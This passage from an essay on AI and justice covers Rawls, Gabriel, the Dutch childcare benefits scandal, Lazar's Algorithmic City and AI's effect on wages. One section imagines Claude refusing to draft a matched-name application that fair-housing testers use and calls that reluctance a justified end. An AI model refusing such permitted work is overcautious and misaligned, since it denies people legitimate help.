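The second step is a reply to the objection that algorithms are only tools and that justice concerns the institutions that use them. In Gabriel's view, a welfare office that adopts a scoring system becomes a different institution, with different effects on its clients. The fifth step needs more care because Rawls judged the basic structure as a whole. A tax that is hard on some poor people could still be just if the whole system served them well, so it does not follow that every piece of software must satisfy every principle separately.

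Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems his theory would govern. His conclusions are demanding and do not favor his employer, but he says much more about how to design and use AI than about who should own the companies that make it. Readers should probably keep his job in mind when considering that difference in emphasis.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state helps working parents pay for childcare. From April 2013 to November 2019, its tax office used a computer model to find childcare and housing benefit applications that might contain errors. According to a government letter to the lower house of parliament, staff handled the applications with the highest risk scores by hand, and the office delayed payment until they had finished. The office stopped using the model for good in July 2020.

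Parents suffered most when the office decided they had broken the rules. For years it demanded back a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, from parents who could not prove they had paid a small share of the costs themselves. Many fell deeply into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress, and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). About 14,740 of these had failed a first, quicker check. Victims receive at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. The upper house of parliament, the Eerste Kamer (2026), reported a total of more than €1.7 billion. These figures cover the whole affair, not only people the model selected. Many parents became victims because officials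 investigated their childcare agency as a group, or because of the repayment rule. This supports Gabriel's view that we should judge the office, its rules and its software together, since an analyst who examined only the model would have missed the repayment rule that ruined people.

### Four requirements

Gabriel derives a requirement of publicity from Rawls's view that the basic structure must be justifiable to everyone who lives under it. Under this requirement, anyone who uses AI in a key institution must give a public reason for doing so, test the system and explain in plain language how it performs. The Dutch model had an acceptable purpose, to prevent mistakes and abuse, but parents could not find out what information it used. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021) records that the government disclosed the model on request in November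 2021, sixteen months after abandoning it. The risk that cheats would study a published model may justify keeping its exact weights secret, but not the kinds of information it uses.

Rawls's basic liberties include equal treatment under the rule of law, so an institution may not apply its rules unevenly because of prejudice. Gabriel sees no reason to be more lenient when the prejudice comes from software. He adds that the list of liberties can grow as technology changes, and that it may now need to include privacy. The Dutch model also failed to respect these liberties. The country's data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, according to a research report published by the Eerste Kamer (2024). DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) adds that the tax office should not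 even have kept records of people's second nationality. The office had also told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud, according to an internal investigation reported in WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, found that parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely as others to come under suspicion, according to the trade site Nextens.

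Fair equality of opportunity requires more than equal treatment at the moment of decision, so Gabriel wants AI to help offset existing disadvantages. Childcare benefit affects opportunity because it allows parents to work. An official analysis for the Tweede Kamer found that single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those the model selected. Removing nationality from the model would not have ended the discrimination, because an indicator based on age and citizen service number also had a discriminatory effect. Gabriel acknowledges that treating individuals consistently can conflict with producing similar results across groups, but does not resolve the conflict.

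The difference principle is the most demanding. Gabriel holds that AI in a key institution must not make the worst-off worse off, and should ideally do more for them than any alternative design would. The Dutch system failed even the lower standard, since it delayed money to people who had little. A better design was also easy to find, since officials could have used the same scores to decide which parents to phone and help correct their forms while the payments continued. Gabriel adds that paying people afterwards is not enough if a better design would have prevented the harm. The Dutch case supports this, because compensation has been slow and imprecise. About 60% of recognised victims received the flat minimum, and by July 2026 the government was answering questions from parliament about possible overcompensation, as the finance ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*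 (2026) shows.

Gabriel is less clear about who the worst-off are. He refers at one point to the least advantaged member of society and at another to the least advantaged member of the system in question. In the mortgage market, the latter may be a fairly comfortable family. With childcare benefit, the least advantaged claimant is closer to the least advantaged member of society, so the Dutch case is an easy one for him.

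It is also easy because much of what happened was already illegal under ordinary law. The regulator did not need a theory of justice to fine the tax office for using nationality. Rawls is more useful for the parts that discrimination law covers less well, such as a model that singles out people with low incomes, or a rule that makes people repay a year's allowance over a small mistake.

### Choosing principles behind a veil

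Gabriel applied principles that Rawls had already derived. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and six colleagues at DeepMind, including Gabriel, asked whether real people would choose similar principles for AI.

The researchers recruited 2,508 people in Britain for an online game about harvesting trees. Each player had a field, and some fields had many more trees than others. A larger harvest earned a larger bonus. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the rich fields, or help the players who started with the poorest fields. Some chose before they knew which field they would get, and the others chose afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, which the researchers disclosed at the start only in the fourth study.

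| Study | People recruited | What was different | How much the veil raised the odds of helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested trees in real time | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Principles had only the labels "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

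If half of the people who know their field choose to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would raise that share to about 72%. In the company's summary, *How can we build human values into AI?*, Gabriel and McKee (2023) wrote that people behind the veil preferred to help the worst-off in all five versions. Readers could easily miss that the veil itself made no significant difference in the fifth.

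The researchers then gave each person a new field and asked what they would choose in another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a selfish reason to switch. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had not. Few people stuck with maximising the harvest once it would hurt them, whether they had chosen behind the veil (29%) or not (33%). This roughly matches Rawls's prediction that people would still accept his principles after the veil was lifted. But the second round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping to a principle.

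Weidinger and colleagues think fairness explains the choices better than caution does. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so they may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. The fourth study is also puzzling if fairness explains the choices, because participants still tended to help the worst-off when they knew nobody else was in the game to be fair to.

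A more serious limitation is that participants had only two options. The strongest rival to Rawls's difference principle is a mixed principle that guarantees a minimum and then maximises the average. Earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for such principles, but nobody in the tree game could choose one. The results therefore show that a veil can make people less selfish about an AI assistant, but they give little support to the difference principle in particular. The researchers suggest testing mixed principles next.

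### Ideal principles and global products

Rawls designed his principles for a society whose members mostly comply with them and whose circumstances are favourable. Societies that use AI do not meet these conditions. The economist Amartya Sen objected more generally that we can compare two unjust arrangements without knowing what a perfectly just one would be like.

Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, shows how the problem arises in practice. She turns Rawls's principles into guidelines for organisations, in a strict order of priority. One guideline forbids employers to use AI in hiring unless they have dealt with bias in the data and the algorithm and can explain the results. She thinks these conditions are close to impossible to meet with the data now in use. Employers also cannot defend a biased system by arguing that human recruiters are biased too, because human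 recruiters should meet the same standard.

Suppose that recruiters unfairly reject 30 of every 100 qualified immigrants, and that an imperfect program would reject 15. Under her guideline, the recruiters would stay, and 15 more of every 100 would be unfairly rejected. She could reply that a program may reject the same people everywhere, and Creel and Hellman's argument supports this. But that is a reason to compare the actual effects of the recruiters and the program rather than insist on a standard that neither meets. Gabriel's approach works better here because he compares a system with alternative designs. In the Dutch case, we can say that a telephone call would have been better than a frozen payment without first describing a perfectly just society.

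Gabriel's theory has more difficulty with borders. Rawls wrote for a single society, and in his later work on international justice he rejected a worldwide difference principle in favour of a duty to help poorly placed societies. Westerstrand points out that private companies control most AI systems and operate in many countries at once, including undemocratic ones. The theory can be applied easily to the Dutch tax office, which belongs to one state and serves its people, but not to a chatbot used in many countries. If we judge ChatGPT only by its effects on the worst-off Americans, we leave out the labellers in Nairobi. Philosophers such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge have long argued that the world economy is enough like a basic structure for Rawls's principles to apply to it. Gabriel would need a similar argument to extend his theory to the companies with the widest influence.

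### Recognition and generative AI

Chatbots and image generators are also open to a complaint that has little to do with who gets what. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, point out that these systems constantly describe social groups and guess which ones a user belongs to, and that they can play the part of a member. An image generator that always draws doctors as men and nurses as women may help to keep women in a lower position, even though it has not refused anybody a job or a loan.

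Developers often try to make such portrayals more accurate, for example by comparing a model's answers with surveys of the group concerned, but Engelmann and Susser think accuracy is the wrong goal. When one scholar studied image searches in the early 2010s, most American doctors were men, so pictures of male doctors were accurate but could still reinforce a hierarchy. It is also unclear who may decide what counts as an accurate portrayal of a group. And the members of a religion or nation disagree about what defines it, so a model that learns an average answer will favour some of them over others.

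They turn instead to the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that justice requires "parity of participation", meaning that all adults can deal with one another as peers. People need both enough resources to do this and institutions that do not mark them as inferior. Her example is a Black banker on Wall Street who cannot get a taxi to stop for him. More money would not solve this problem. The standard also rules out some demands for recognition, such as white supremacists' complaint that equality injures their self-esteem, because satisfying them would put other people beneath them.

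A follower of Rawls can reply that Rawls counted the social bases of self-respect among the goods a just society distributes, and Gabriel mentions them too. This is fair, but it gives little guidance on what to do. Respect is not easily divided into shares, and a larger payment may not make up for an insult. Dutch officials seem to have recognised this in compensating parents whom the state had treated as cheats. Each parent gets a case worker, who writes down the parent's own account of what happened and, if the parent was a victim, apologises on behalf of the government.

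Fraser's standard is hard to apply to a machine that answers millions of requests a day. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it had drawn Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google had adjusted the model to vary the people it drew, which made sense for a picture of a doctor but was absurd for one of the Wehrmacht. Engelmann and Susser accept that no formula can measure parity, and want the public to decide such questions together. They do not explain how the public would do this, and in the meantime Google has to choose what Gemini draws when somebody asks for a doctor.

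### Are private products part of the basic structure?

On one reading of Rawls, his principles of justice do not apply directly to private companies such as Google. The principles apply to the basic structure of society, and Westerstrand explains that scholars disagree about what this structure includes. Some include only institutions that can legally coerce people, while others include any institution with a profound effect on people's lives. Rawls's own remarks support both readings. Westerstrand takes the broad view and applies Rawls's principles to every organisation that provides or uses AI.

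That goes too far, because if every such organisation had to satisfy the difference principle, a bakery that used AI to plan its orders would have to plan them in whatever way most helped the poorest. Rawls wanted fair rules for the economy partly so that people could pursue their own aims within them. Even for a bank, it seems more sensible to apply the difference principle to the laws on lending, competition and tax than to each loan program.

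Gabriel is more cautious. He thinks search and recommendation systems probably affect people's lives profoundly enough, but he is unsure whether they affect background justice. He argues that even products outside the basic structure must be compatible with just institutions. Rawls similarly left the media out of the basic structure but expected them to give citizens a fair chance of political influence. Gabriel adds that developers have "duties of deployment" to support just institutions and not to subvert them. He also agrees with Winner that citizens should have a say in technologies that affect them deeply enough. He answers the worry that this would crowd out private experiments by arguing that people are freer when practices that could interfere with their freedom are regulated.

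The landlords' scoring program fits this account fairly well. The state already sets the rules for renting, and it could require landlords to give reasons, limit the data they use or let tenants appeal. Social networks and search engines are harder to fit to it, because the companies that run them write many of the rules under which people meet, speak and find things out, and can change those rules overnight without a legislature's approval.

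## 2022 to 2026: when private algorithmic power is justified

Claire Benn and Seth Lazar made the most explicit case for judging digital companies by their power instead of by the rights of individual users. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), they consider the use of AI to gather and analyse people's data and then show them advertisements, search results or recommended videos chosen to change their behaviour. Critics usually say this invades people's privacy, exploits them and manipulates them. As Zimmermann and colleagues explain in their introduction to the paper, Benn and Lazar think each complaint carries little weight when an individual makes it about her own treatment. They replace it with a complaint about what the practice does to a whole society.

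The difference affects whether a critic's cause needs popular support to be just. The abolitionists' cause was just however few people supported it, because each slave had a claim to freedom. But a campaign for national independence is hardly just if the nation does not want independence. Benn and Lazar think criticism of the digital economy mostly resembles the campaign for independence. Nobody has a personal right to one particular distribution of power and knowledge, so people have to decide together which they want.

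### Privacy, exploitation and manipulation

Suppose a music app infers from a woman's playlists and browsing that she is probably gay, something she has told nobody. She might object that the data belong to her and that the company had no right to draw this conclusion. Benn and Lazar doubt both claims. The app and its user produced the listening record together, and a list of songs is not sensitive in itself. The inference also depends on the records of thousands of other listeners, who cannot all have sole control of the same data. Finally, they see nothing wrong in merely drawing a sound conclusion from facts one is entitled to know. This last claim is doubtful, because a man who spends his evenings working out a colleague's sexuality from things she has let slip seems to wrong her, even if he never acts on what he learns.

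Still, a right to refuse would not help the woman much. A company may need full data from only about a fifth of its users to learn which habits go with which traits. It can then guess everyone else's traits from the few details they cannot avoid revealing, such as their device and internet address. Once that many users have agreed, a person who refuses gains almost nothing unless she gives up the service, and few people can do without the internet.

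The structural complaint about privacy is that companies profit from influence, which gives them a lasting reason to record more and more of life. Uber's founder used to entertain people with "God View", a display of where the company's customers were. Households have bought doorbell cameras that pass footage to the police, although many would have protested if the government had tried to install them. Each recording may be harmless, but anyone who can combine them gains power over the people recorded, who are then less free and no longer that person's equals. Benn and Lazar also rely on an individual right to privacy, which is each person's claim to some space where nobody is watching, and they explain how millions of harmless-looking transactions come to threaten it.

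Benn and Lazar define exploitation as one party using an advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get terms that the other would have refused from a more equal position. A single user has a weak complaint of this kind, because her data are worth almost nothing alone. Benn and Lazar compare her to someone who owns one piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle, when many other people own copies of the same piece and the buyer has to pay for assembling the whole. In 2021 Meta took in about $118 billion, or roughly $40 for each of Facebook's 2.9 billion monthly users. Many users would have thought $40 a fair price for a year of the service.

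The users are in a stronger position together, since without them there would be no puzzle. If they could bargain as a group, they would surely ask for more, and Benn and Lazar think they should ask for control as well as money. In 2020 Apple and Google built a system that let phones warn people who had been near somebody with COVID-19, and they barred health authorities' apps that used it from collecting locations. That may have been the right balance between privacy and public health, but two companies chose it and elected governments had to accept it. "Exploitation" may be the wrong word for this, because billions of people who never acted together did not agree to any terms as a group, but the complaint about control is convincing without that word.

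Benn and Lazar say that one person manipulates another by undermining her power to decide, for instance by playing on her fears. Targeted advertising does some of this, but people are harder to sway when a decision matters to them. Lazar's example of an evenly divided electorate shows the greater danger. If a company sends a political message to 10 million voters and changes one mind in 1,000, it hardly wrongs any individual voter, but it moves 10,000 votes. If those voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 20,000. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

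They call this stochastic manipulation, and think it is wrong mainly because it gives a few people so much power over a population. It can also damage trust even when it fails, because people who believe that somebody is manipulating their neighbours have less reason to argue with them in good faith. However, the example leaves out the opposing candidate. If both candidates buy the same advertising, much of the effect may cancel out, and the greater danger is then a company that favours one of them. A defender of individual rights could fairly reply that every citizen has a right to as much political influence as any other, and that the message violates this right. But a citizen could not discover that violation by asking only how the message had affected her.

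Fixing these problems would take a good deal of power. A platform that wants to stop lies from spreading has to decide what is false, and one that protects its users' data from other companies keeps the data for itself. Benn and Lazar did not want to leave such power with the companies, but they thought giving it to governments would be worse. They called this a crisis of legitimacy.

### The Algorithmic City

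Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, asks what would make such power acceptable. He focuses on algorithmic intermediaries, which are computational systems that connect people and actively shape how they relate. Examples include social networks, search engines, dating apps, chatbots and the software that monitors workers in Amazon's warehouses. A tool like COMPAS is not an intermediary, because it informs a judge's decision but the judge and defendant do not deal with each other through it. By the same test, the landlords' scoring program is not an intermediary either, though a rental website that decides which tenants see which apartments would be. Lazar calls the whole network of social relations that run through such systems the "Algorithmic City".

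Suppose nearly everyone in a town rents through one website. The owner, who can bury a listing or close an account, has power over landlords and tenants. The website also changes the power landlords and tenants have over each other. If landlords can rate tenants but can't be rated themselves, a tenant will hesitate to complain about the heating. Over the years the website may change the town itself, for example by steering people with similar incomes into the same districts.

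The town council can govern the same market by law, for instance by fining landlords who refuse families with children. Lazar compares this kind of power to a river's banks, which limit where the water can go but otherwise let it flow. The website's power is more like the bonds between the water's molecules, because landlords and tenants on the site can deal with each other only in the ways it provides. If its designers don't want landlords to screen out families, they can leave out the button for doing so.

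Intermediaries have always had some of this power. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago destroys a marriage by controlling what a husband believes about his wife. He can adapt his lies as he goes, but he can deceive only a few people at a time. Language and custom shape what millions of people can say and do, but nobody can change them at will. An algorithmic intermediary can reach as many people as a language does, and the company that runs it can still change it at will. When Mark Zuckerberg decided to reduce divisive political posts on Facebook, the company could change what billions of people saw. Responsibility is therefore easier to assign than in Young's example, because the owner of a website can redesign it, whereas no single person could redesign the housing market that failed Sandy.

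Lazar does not want to abolish this power, because people gain too much from these systems to give them up and somebody has to govern the relations between users. On a rental website without rules, for example, tenants could easily be swindled. He judges the power by his three tests of justified ends, legitimate procedure and proper authority. The tests protect three values: freedom from wrongful interference and from the risk of it, relations in which people treat one another as equals, and a community's ability to shape the terms on which its members live together. Good results alone do not justify the power, because even if the website's owner sets excellent rules as he pleases, tenants are still at risk from his next decision, are not his equals and have no part in making the rules.

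### Why each test is difficult

Lazar argues that authority is more basically a right to govern, meaning to settle a community's norms and put them into effect, and that other people have a matching duty not to resist. Philosophers have usually defined authority more narrowly, as a right to make laws, punish people who break them and expect obedience. To show what this definition misses, Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world where most people spend most of their time and where software makes it impossible to break the rules. A resident cannot hit anybody, and a forbidden message never arrives. Meta has done something similar on a small scale by putting a boundary around each user's avatar in its virtual world that other avatars cannot cross. Residents of Pre-Emptopolis can still ask what gives its designers the right to choose the rules, even though it makes no sense to ask whether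 they have a duty to obey rules they cannot break.

Lazar thinks only the community subject to a power can grant this right, through democratic procedures. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions about posts, therefore lacks it. He thinks the board's rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but the board exists only because Facebook decided to create it.

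Procedure is a problem because software does not automatically have some of law's good qualities. A legislature that wants people to comply without constant policing has to tell them what the law is. Law also leaves room for the open disobedience that Susskind feared software would prevent. Lazar calls these qualities "accidental virtues" and compares them to the fairness of insurance. While insurers cannot predict who will fall ill, the lucky have to share the costs of the unlucky. If genetic tests made illness predictable, a society would have to secure that fairness on purpose. Software similarly removes the need to publicize rules and the room to protest against them. A rental website can hide some tenants from landlords without telling anybody that such a rule exists. Its designers would have to deliberately give users ways to influence the rules, see how the company applies them, hold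 it to account, and resist when everything else fails.

Legislators have begun to require some of this. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or closes an account must give its reasons and hear the user's complaint. The user can then take the dispute to an outside body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

The test of justified ends raises the question of whether those who govern can stay neutral between reasonable ideas of a good life, as liberals have long hoped. A town can come fairly close by keeping order in the square and letting people say what they like there, but a social network has to rank posts. Lazar argues that its designers also cannot claim merely to have permitted what users do, because they built and maintain every option the network offers. He adds that when designers try to stand back, the result is reliably toxic. He would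 therefore give up strict neutrality, if necessary, and aim for a pluralism that respects people's freedom and equality.

An experiment during the 2020 American election supports only part of this. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, showed some users posts in chronological order. These users saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less abuse. So, as Lazar says, even the simplest ordering favours some posts over others, but it does not make everything worse.

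### Law can also work in silence

Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, replies that Lazar exaggerates the difference between software and law. Some options, such as being married or winning the World Cup, exist only because an institution recognises them, and any institution can remove such an option by not recognising it. Under the doctrine of coverture, an American wife could not keep property in her own name. No policeman had to stop her, because the law treated her as an extension of her husband. Other abilities, such as speech, are much harder to control, and software is not much better than law at controlling them. When China suppressed criticism of its COVID lockdowns in 2022, some protesters held up blank sheets of paper in the street, and others got past online filters by repeatedly posting "good" and "yes".

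She applies the same reasoning to neutrality. A town that puts armrests in the middle of its park benches has decided that nobody will sleep on them, so physical places are not neutral either. A network that lets people post text does not endorse every sentence they write, so Lazar overstates the link between enabling something and endorsing it.

Jørgensen is right that law can work silently, and her examples show how much injustice we would miss by looking only at threats of punishment. But her Italian example also points to a difference she does not discuss, which is whether people can turn to an independent court. In 2023, prosecutors in Padua moved to strike from birth certificates the names of lesbian mothers who had not given birth. The mothers fought this, and judges in Padua rejected the request in 2024. In 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled that the law must recognise both women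 when a couple has agreed to have a child through fertility treatment abroad. A person who loses an option on a platform seldom has a court like that to turn to. Whether somebody independent can order the option restored may matter more than whether law or software took it away.

Jørgensen would also start with the governed and ask what options they need to escape oppression, whereas Lazar starts with those who govern and asks what gives them the right. Her approach covers cases like Sandy's, in which no particular person holds the power. She takes the idea of a right to the city from the philosopher Quill Kukla and extends it to digital life. A right to the city is a right to help shape the place where one lives, as well as to use it.

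Three other scholars commented on Lazar's work when he presented it at Stanford in January 2023. According to the university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, the sociologist Marion Fourcade discussed his lecture on governing the Algorithmic City, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed a second lecture, on the distribution of attention online. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen joined Jørgensen in a seminar on both. Fourcade had already written with Jenna Burrell about a "society of algorithms", which includes every way algorithms affect society, while Lazar's city includes only those that connect people. The first lecture came out as a journal article in 2025, according to Lazar's research group, MINT Lab. Oxford University Press will publish both lectures, the four commentaries and Lazar's reply as *The Algorithmic City*. The Norwegian bookseller Bibliotekenes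 expects the book on 11 February 2027 and lists it as free to read online.

In *Algorithms and the justification of power*, MacInnes raises two further worries after hearing Lazar speak in Toronto. The first is that Lazar concentrates on private companies, although many governments outside the West direct digital platforms themselves. The second is that a community's self-determination can threaten its members' freedom, since ordinary users often pressure one another to conform. This second worry is serious, because the tenants of a town might, for example, vote to keep former prisoners off the rental website. Lazar's other two values, freedom and equality, would count against such a rule, but he does not say how to rank the three when they conflict.

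### The republican complaint and the workplace

Republicans, in Pettit's sense, reach a similar conclusion more directly, because they hold that even a company that treats people well can dominate them. In *Digital Domination* (2022), the political theorist Ugur Aytac argues that social media companies dominate people as citizens. They can silence political speech and design their networks so that thoughtful argument takes more effort than abuse. A citizen who wants to protest against the government or the company may then depend on the company to be heard. Aytac later proposed that boards of randomly chosen citizens should govern the platforms' algorithms, so that neither owners nor governments would control them.

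James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad apply the idea to drivers and couriers in *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy* (2022). An app may set a courier's pay, offer or withhold jobs, track how she works and suspend her account. Even if she has never had any trouble, she has good reason to avoid displeasing the company. In their account, the owners and managers dominate her, and the algorithm is a means of doing so.

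Lazar rejects the republican idea of freedom. He thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to remove every possibility of interference, and that "domination" combines several wrongs that are easier to understand separately. The two views differ when a company is very unlikely to misuse its power. Lazar could then say that the courier's freedom is fairly secure, although she is not the owner's equal and has no say in the rules. A republican would say that she is also unfree. But Pettit asks only for enough protection that people can look one another in the eye, which is less extreme than the view Lazar rejects. In practice, Lazar and the republicans both want people to be able to challenge decisions.

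European law has moved in that direction where people's livelihoods are at stake. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber had in effect left the dismissal of several drivers to software, and ordered it to explain the decisions to them. A 2024 European Union directive goes further and requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

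According to Zimmermann and colleagues, Vredenburgh's objection to opaque software at work holds even if the software hides no unfairness. On her account, people are free only if they can reflect on their place in the social world, which requires understanding what is supposed to justify their workplace and the economy around it. For example, a warehouse worker's scanner may show her where to go next and how fast. If she does not know whether the pace comes from a customer's deadline or from a manager's wish to employ fewer people, she cannot tell whether to accept it, put up with it or organise against it. Working alone makes this harder, because she has nobody to compare instructions with.

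Publishing the scanner's code would not help the worker, but a manager could explain the pace in a sentence. Factories kept their workers uninformed long before computers, and Vredenburgh's argument condemns that too. Its weakness is that understanding a decision does not give workers the power to change it. A courier who knows that the company cut her pay to raise its profits is no better able to stop the cut. She also needs the republicans' right to challenge the decision.

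### Consent and leaving

A liberal may think that these writers take private services too seriously. A state can imprison people, and few people can easily move to another state. But nobody has to join Facebook, and anyone who dislikes its rules can leave. A chess club may have silly rules without wronging its members, because they chose to join.

Lazar replies that leaving does not protect people from what a network does to everyone else. A woman who closes her account still lives in a country whose elections the network affects. Staying is also weak evidence of consent if every alternative is bad or all her friends are on the same network, since a choice between two awful rulers gives neither of them authority. Nor do equals settle the rules of a shared life by telling each other to take them or leave them. A threat to leave may get a person better treatment without giving her any say in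 those rules.

Lazar has another, less convincing argument. He thinks it would be unjust for a badly run network to justify its power by pointing to a well-run rival, because it would be benefiting from the rival's care. But where people really can move without losing anything, those who stay on the worse network presumably like something about it, and it is not clear that anybody is wronging them.

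So the liberal is right about the chess club but not about Facebook, and many services fall in between. Lazar accepts that the standards should be stricter when more is at stake, which he judges by the interests a power affects, how much of life it covers and how few people control it. By these measures, losing a Google account is much less serious than being sent to war, but a handful of executives now influence friendships, romance and political debate, areas that liberal states mostly leave alone. Governments can also make leaving easier, as the European Union does by requiring WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival services that ask to connect. Lazar warns that this makes rules harder to enforce, because people who harass others can also go elsewhere.

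Another defense of private power is that a democratic state can lend a company its authority by regulating it. Lazar objects that many users live outside the regulating state. He also thinks a state should not license private rulers, just as employment law does not make it acceptable for bosses to govern workers without giving them a say. His point about borders is strong for a global network, since American legislators have no right to set the terms of debate in Kenya. It does not apply to the rental website, which a town could license as it licenses taxis. The tenants can already vote for the town council, and a separate election among the website's users might only weaken it.

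### Claude and the three tests

AI assistants are intermediaries too, because people use them to write to one another and to summarize what others have written. Anthropic trains its assistant, Claude, partly by a method called Constitutional AI. As Lazar describes it, one copy of a model writes two answers to each of many requests, and another copy picks the answer that better fits a written principle. Anthropic uses these choices to train another model that scores answers, and then adjusts Claude until it reliably gives answers that score well. Lazar points out that this method, usually thought of as a way to govern an AI system, also governs the users, because it determines what they can get the system to do. He adds that the system itself exercises power, because nobody at the company decides how the principles apply to a particular request.

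Anthropic's first published principles, from 2023, drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Lazar complained that the principles were ambiguous and had no order of priority. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer document that explains its reasons and generally ranks safety first, then ethics, then the company's more specific guidelines, then helpfulness.

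Suppose a landlord turns down a tenant who suspects that her foreign name was the reason. She asks Claude to write a second application with the same details under an English name. Fair-housing groups use this method to detect discrimination, but a swindler might also want a false application. Even if Claude is wrong to refuse, a general reluctance to help people deceive each other serves a justified end. Anthropic leaves such cases largely to Claude's judgement, which is sensible because any fixed rule would sometimes be wrong. So Claude may well pass the first test, although people will disagree about individual answers.

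The result on procedure is mixed. The tenant can read Anthropic's document, and OpenAI, whose rules Lazar called secret, has also published a long specification since May 2024. But she could not have predicted the refusal from the document, and the same request worded differently might have succeeded. A business that offers Claude to its customers can add instructions that those customers do not see. Anthropic wants Claude to at least tell people what it will not help with, so they can look elsewhere. The tenant can rephrase her request or send a complaint, but nobody independent has to hear her case.

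Claude does worst on authority. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its rules, and in 2023 it let about a thousand Americans propose and vote on principles for an experimental model. But the company decided whether to ask and what to do with the answers. In the 2026 document, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anybody gain power illegitimately, and to consider whether the process is fair, the power is subject to real checks, and its holders act openly. By those standards, Anthropic's own rule-making is fairly open but poorly checked.

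The tenant can leave more easily than a Facebook user, because she loses no friends by switching to another assistant and could write the application herself. That makes Anthropic's lack of authority less troubling. This lack would matter more if every company drew the same lines, or if landlords and tenants came to deal with each other mainly through AI agents. According to MINT Lab's summary of a 2025 paper, Lazar, Sayash Kapoor and Noam Kolt warn that agents controlled by the big platforms would increase surveillance and make those platforms harder to leave. They want agents that users control, broad public access to models and computing power, and open standards that let an agent work with any service. An agent the tenant controlled could search several rental websites and find apartments that one of them had hidden from her. Somebody would still have to write its rules, and even if she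 wrote them herself, the landlords it dealt with would have had no say in them.

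## 2020 to 2026: who should receive the gains from AI

An AI agent may help a tenant find a better apartment, but most people still need wages to pay the rent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, a proportion economists call the labour share. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, patents and companies. If AI systems come to do most of the work, more of the income will go to their owners.

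### Why wages kept pace with machines

Machines used to raise wages because somebody had to run them. In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel compare capital to hammers. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, but an extra pair of hands is worth more when hammers are plentiful.

Suppose owners have machines worth 100 that earn 10% a year, or 10, and they double the number of machines. If there are too few workers to run them all, the return may drop to 4%. The owners receive only 8, while firms bid up wages to attract staff. If robots can run the machines, the return may drop only to 9%, and the owners receive 18.

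The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. It is the percentage by which they change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. As capital accumulates, its owners' share of income falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the United States. They therefore reject the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the accumulation of capital has long made inequality worse, but they expect it to do so in the future because of AI.

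This could happen without anyone breaking a rule, as in Young's housing market. But legislators write the laws on property, patents, inheritance and tax that determine who owns the machines and how much owners keep. Those laws belong to the basic structure, so the people who live under them can ask for a justification. An owner may answer that she earned her shares by working or taking risks. That answer becomes less convincing as more of the income goes to people who inherited shares in companies that AI systems run.

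### One economy, four outcomes

A hypothetical country of 100 people produces 100 units of income a year. Wages make up 60% of that income, and the rest goes to owners of capital. Ninety people earn 90% of the wages (54 units) and receive 8 units from the fifth of the capital they own, for a total of 62. Then AI doubles output to 200 units, and the share paid in wages falls to 20%. The ninety now receive 36 units in wages and 32 from capital, for a total of 68. The government could tax capital income at 25% and divide the revenue equally among all 100 people, or everyone could own an equal share of the capital.

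| | Income of the ninety | Their share of output | A typical worker who starts with no capital | Average person in the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 62 | 62% | $30,000 | $190,000 |
| After AI, no new policy | 68 | 34% | $20,000 | $660,000 |
| After AI, 25% tax paid out equally | 96 | 48% | $40,000 | $520,000 |
| After AI, equal ownership | 180 | 90% | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Without a new policy, the ninety gain slightly as a group, but a worker with no capital loses a third of her income. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

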